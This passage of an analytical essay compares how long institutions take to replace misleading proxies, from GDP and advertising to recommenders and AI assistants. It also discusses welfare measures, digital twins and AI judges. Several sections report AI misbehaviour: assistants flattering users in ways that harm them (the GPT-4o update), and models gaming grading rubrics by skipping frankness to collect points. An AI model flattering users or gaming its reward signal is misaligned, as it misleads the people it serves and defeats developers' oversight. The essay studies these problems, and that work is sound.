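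| Someone devises a usable alternative | 2022: the same researchers' tests | March 2025: OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial |
| Someone collects it routinely | 2025: OpenAI begins adding tests to its release process | Unclear, though companies have published single studies |
| It governs decisions | In part, from 2025 | Not as a goal of training by mid-2026, according to Anderson and colleagues |

For flattery, the invention lag was less than a year and the adoption lag about two and a half years. The failure of the GPT-4o update led OpenAI to use tests that already existed. Those early tests were too narrow to catch everything wrong with the update, which gives the failure-first view some support.

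For wellbeing, the invention lag was about three years, and lack of knowledge explains little of it. As in advertising, the surveys and trials already existed, but people lacked a reason to combine them. The adoption lag has lasted more than a year and a half so far, which is short compared with the lag for national income.

OpenAI acted within days in April 2025 partly because anyone could recognize the flattery in a single answer and show it to others. Luettgau and colleagues found that their participants were no better off three weeks after taking the model's advice, which nobody could have seen from one answer. A company that doesn't run such a study is unlikely to hear about this problem from its users.

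## What the record predicts for AI

Institutions have been slowest to measure harms and benefits that nobody can see in a single answer, click or sale. The table lists the dates from four industries, with a separate row for each goal that a better measure might serve.

| Goal | Proxy under pressure | Gap stated | Usable alternative | Routine collection | Governs decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
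| National income: people's welfare | 1961 | 1933 | 1972 | 1990 | Not yet, in most countries |
| Advertising: extra sales | By 1914 | By 1923 | Early 1960s | 2010s | In part, from 2012 |
| Advertising: the audience's welfare | By 1923 | By 1958 | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Recommenders: items people value | By 2011 | 2011 | 1994 | 2014 | In part, from 2016 |
| Recommenders: users' wellbeing | 2012 | By 2017 | 2018 | In part, by 2020 | Not yet |
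| AI assistants: avoiding flattery | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | In part, from 2025 |
| AI assistants: users' wellbeing | 2022 | By April 2025 | March 2025 | Unclear | Not yet, by mid-2026 |

### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Both lags appear to be shorter for newer systems. The invention lag was 11 years for national income and about 50 for advertisers, but no more than six for recommenders or AI assistants. Where organizations have at least partly adopted a better measure, the adoption lag fell from about 50 years to five and then to two and a half.

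Part of this trend is an illusion. Developers began training assistants on people's preferences in 2022, so any adoption lag that had ended by 2026 lasted at most about four years, and a longer one could not yet have been observed. It is fairer to compare AI now with national income in 1965, four years after governments made growth a joint target. AI is still ahead in that comparison, because nobody had a usable alternative to national income in 1965. But AI researchers also inherited decades of life satisfaction surveys, which Kuznets did not have.

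The lag may also be better measured in rounds of optimization than in calendar years, counting each time someone optimized for the proxy before a better measure took over. Countries compile their accounts by shared international rules, and laws, budgets and forecasts depend on the results, whereas YouTube could change its ranking formula without asking anyone. If a government sets a new growth target every five years, the 54 years since Nordhaus and Tobin's measure contain about 11 rounds. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, about five a year, two and a half years contain about 12. By this count, AI developers were no quicker than governments.

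Who gains from the better measure seems to matter more than the date. Advertisers, platforms and OpenAI adopted measures that saved them money, kept their users or spared them further embarrassment. In the four rows about how people's lives are going, the organizations had little to gain, and hardly any have used a better measure to make decisions. This suggests AI developers will soon fix the faults that drive customers away and leave the others for much longer.

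### Which cases people remember

The table has only seven rows, all about proxies that became notorious. Suppose that half of all bad proxies last 2 years before someone replaces them and half last 50, and that a historian's chance of hearing about one is proportional to how long it lasted. The true average is 26 years, but the average among the proxies the historian hears about is 48 years, and 96% of those are the long-lived kind. Proxies that work attract even less attention than short-lived bad ones.

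The cases also influenced one another. Google sells search ads, owns YouTube and builds an AI assistant, and Meta has products of all three kinds. If managers at these companies are used to judging changes by short experiments, that habit could explain delays in three industries. The record is therefore good evidence that delays can last decades, but it is a poor guide to their typical length.

### Drug trials as a counterexample

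A fairer sample would include cases where a good measure came before heavy optimization. Drug testing is probably the best candidate. Since 1938, American companies have had to prove that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 that they work, according to the National Academies' *Accelerated Approval Background*. A usable method existed by 1948, when British researchers tested streptomycin by choosing at random which tuberculosis patients would receive it. Companies now screen enormous numbers of compounds, and most of that screening began after the law had settled what counted as success.

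But both laws followed disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and in 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Drug testing therefore shows that people can devise a good measure before a bad one fails, but not that they will adopt it without a failure.

The standard has also loosened. Trials that wait to see whether patients live longer are slow, so in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed approving some drugs based on a "surrogate endpoint", a sign, such as a blood test result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA knew the danger, and cited a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, in which 63 people taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. More recently, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming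 Hope*, FDA officials have described accepting a broader range of evidence for surrogates than they used to.

Patients can gain from a quick proxy too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites an estimate that getting drugs to market a year sooner raises research spending by 7 to 23%. It also warns that poorly validated proxies lead regulators to approve drugs that don't help, such as aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in 2021.

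The quality-adjusted life year is another partial counterexample. Health economists had devised it by the 1970s, and it gives a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. Since 1999 a public body in England has used it to help decide which treatments the health service should pay for. So a measure fairly close to welfare can guide large amounts of spending for decades, even though drug companies have a strong incentive to exploit it.

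Medicine had an outcome that nearly everyone valued, survival, and a regulator that could keep a product off the market. AI developers could easily copy medicine's control groups, but no major regulator requires them to show that an assistant improves its users' lives before they release it.

### The case for a longer or costlier lag

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would favour goals that are easy to measure. Some goals suit trial and error because the results arrive quickly. A program can try thousands of ways to persuade someone and keep whatever works. Helping the same person find out what is true is harder to score, so people have had to rely on reasoning and judgement. If AI improves trial and error much faster than it improves judgement, institutions that pursue measurable goals will gain power over those that don't.

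People would notice some of the failures and fix them, as they always have, but each fix would add another measure for a system to optimize. One of Christiano's examples is reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime. If the police added a survey of how safe people felt, a capable system could learn to make people feel safe without making them safer. Christiano expected the world to look fine by such measures for a long time, with no obvious moment to stop.

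People can reject absurd recommendations when they check the advice first and recognize the mistake. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer choose a diet for him, and it suggested 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list and tried again. This protection is weaker when a system acts without waiting for approval, or when the mistake looks like good advice.

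Assistants may also change what people want, which would undermine any measure based on those wants. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, for about 10 minutes on average, and 44% of that group said the conversation had changed their views.

The researchers compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. On average, the models moved opinions in similar directions, which is some evidence that the influence was healthy. But unlike the polls, the AI conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shift by worse means.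 What someone wants from life might also be harder to change in 10 minutes than their opinion on a policy.

Finally, learning from failure works only if people can recover from it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a South Korean user describes talking to the company's model, Claude, while a friendship was under strain, and losing the friend. Training a better model later can't undo that. If people let AI make decisions that affect whole economies, some mistakes may be just as permanent and much larger.

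### Interviewing people and predicting their answers

AI could also shorten the lag by making welfare cheaper to measure. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked everyone the same questions and then followed up on their answers. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families. A fixed questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer.

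That is an advance in collecting people's own accounts, though a follow-up question can also suggest an answer. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude. Claude, the product under study, did much of the research, including sorting the answers into categories and picking out quotations.

A more ambitious idea is to predict people's answers without asking them. Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a "digital twin". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins new questions. The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale.

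| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with the person's 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random guesses score 0.63, so an accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins' predictions track differences between people. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for about 4% of those differences. Even with unlimited free predictions, a researcher who would otherwise need to survey 1,000 people would still need about 960. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can match average results while providing little information about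 who differs from the average.

Other results are better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which digital twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 83% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. But a model given only their demographics reached 74%. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports raising the share of exact matches from about 57% to 62% by summarizing each person's history better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error can come from capturing how people usually answer.

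Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models predict the life satisfaction of people from 64 countries using facts such as their income and health. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, who most need help. A developer that relied on such predictions could easily miss the users its assistant was harming.

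Some preference theorists care more about what people would want after careful thought than about their present answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict that. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans deliberated about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for building was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. The researchers gave six models the profiles of 498 real respondents and had the simulated citizens debate. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across models, and all six simulations ended with a majority against building.

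The simulated citizens often changed their minds, but they reached much the same final views whether or not they could see one another's arguments. All six models correctly stated the real panel's decision when asked directly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the failure. The models were given only five facts about each respondent, and richer profiles might help. But the study used models from 2026, including a version of GPT-6, so the problem isn't confined to old systems.

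Interviewing therefore looks much more promising than prediction, because an interviewer learns something new from each person. But cheap interviews mainly shorten the invention lag. When organizations ignored usable surveys they already had, cost was seldom the main reason.

### When the instrument shares the optimizer's errors

Suppose the woman who missed her sister's wedding tells an AI interviewer that she has cut off her family and feels much better. If the interviewer was trained on the same kind of ratings as the assistant that flattered her, it may record this as healthy independence. A second AI could check the interviewer, but only if it makes different mistakes.

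*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. In its formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

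Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority verdicts were less accurate than those of the top three models, so there is a tradeoff between independence and accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges also overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company as the judge, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

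Both studies used questions with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for how well someone's life is going, so shared errors are harder to find. People's own reports months later, or interviews by humans, would provide an outside check on at least some of those errors.

### Written principles instead of a single score

Perhaps AI developers can avoid the old pattern by not optimizing for one number. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have, mostly by explaining the reasons for them. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. This approach is closer to explaining an aim than to rewarding a single measure of it, and a model that understood the reasons might refuse a shortcut that no rule mentioned.

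But training still seems to involve scores. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and to rank possible answers, and a ranking is a simple kind of score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can turn general principles into a "rubric", a checklist for judging answers. A program checks each item, combines the results into a number and trains the model to raise it. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to show how closely its training follows this method.

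*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains how a model can exploit such a checklist. Suppose a rubric for the wedding question gives 4 points for being frank about the sister's feelings, and 2 each for sympathy, practical suggestions and clear writing. A flattering answer that meets every criterion except frankness scores 6 out of 10, while a blunt answer that meets only that one scores 4. The model learns to skip frankness, which is the difficult part, and earn its points from the other criteria.

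Developers can reduce this by giving credit only when several important requirements are all met. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fixed rubrics become outdated as models change, and that gains on a model's own grading may not appear when a stronger judge does the grading. Principles can therefore improve the target, but developers still need an independent measure of what happens to users.

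### A welfare measure offered before the shock

Most people look for a new measure of welfare after something has discredited the old one. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a supplement to GDP before the large economic changes that many people expect from AI. It argues that GDP handles new products badly, and illustrates this with an economy that makes only food and string quartets. Productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% in music. As people get enough to eat, they spend a larger share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%. If nobody had invented the quartet, growth would have stayed at 5%, although people would have been worse off. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that technological progress could speed up enormously with little change in GDP growth.

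Their alternative starts from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one additional death per 10,000 workers, then 10,000 workers together want $10 million for each expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It rises when people's lives get better, but also when an extra dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones separate the two effects with this formula:

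growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

Time preference is how much people discount the future. The last two terms together estimate how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar is changing. People who could earn high interest but still spend now presumably expect extra money to matter less to them later.

In the United States from 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life grew by about 6.0% a year and interest rates averaged 4.7%. Assuming a 1% rate of time preference, welfare grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold overall, whereas it only about doubled under a conventional calculation. The result depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points higher than the rate on short-term government debt, welfare fell by more than half.

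In the preliminary figures that Trammell and Jones presented in March 2026, welfare grew only before 1980 and then fell by about 0.5% a year. That would mean Americans lost a fifth of their welfare while computers, the internet and smartphones spread, even though the method was meant to capture the benefits of new inventions.

The formula also counts a growing fear of death as a growing love of life, so a government could raise the figure by frightening people. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes the economists' own example, in which people may value survival more because they have stopped believing in heaven.

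Other economists are tracking AI's benefits more directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports repeated surveys of how much Americans would have to be paid to give up generative AI. These surveys could mislead in the same way as the TikTok valuations if people come to need AI mainly because everyone else has it. Still, both projects show that economists can propose a measure before the old one fails badly, although neither is yet used to make decisions.

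### Evidence that would favour one forecast

The most telling event would be a developer holding back a well-liked model because a follow-up study found that it made users' lives worse. If several companies did this before a scandal forced them to, a short adoption lag would look likely. If they released models despite such findings, it would be hard to blame the delay on a lack of good measures.

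A trial could test AI interviewers by having the developer's model, models from rival companies and human interviewers each question a random sample of the same assistant's users. If the AI interviewers are reliable, all the interviewers' conclusions should agree with one another and with what happens to the users over the next year. The researchers should repeat the trial after the developer has begun training the assistant on the interviews. If the developer's interviewer then reported improvements that the others couldn't find, the assistant would have learned to exploit that interviewer.

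A developer could test written principles in a similar way, by training two versions of an assistant, one mainly on users' ratings and one mainly on principles, and assigning them to users at random for several months. If users of the version trained on principles did better on outcomes that neither version was trained on, such as keeping friends or sticking to their own plans, AI might be breaking with the earlier pattern.

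Researchers could also avoid relying on notorious cases by listing AI proxies now, before anyone knows which will fail. The list might include test scores for AI tutors, patient ratings for medical chatbots and minutes of use for AI companions. If developers replaced most of these proxies by 2031 without a public scandal, the long delays in the historical record would seem a poor guide to AI. If developers were still optimizing for most of them, and had replaced each of the others after a scandal, the forecast of a long lag would have passed a much fairer test than the historical cases can provide.
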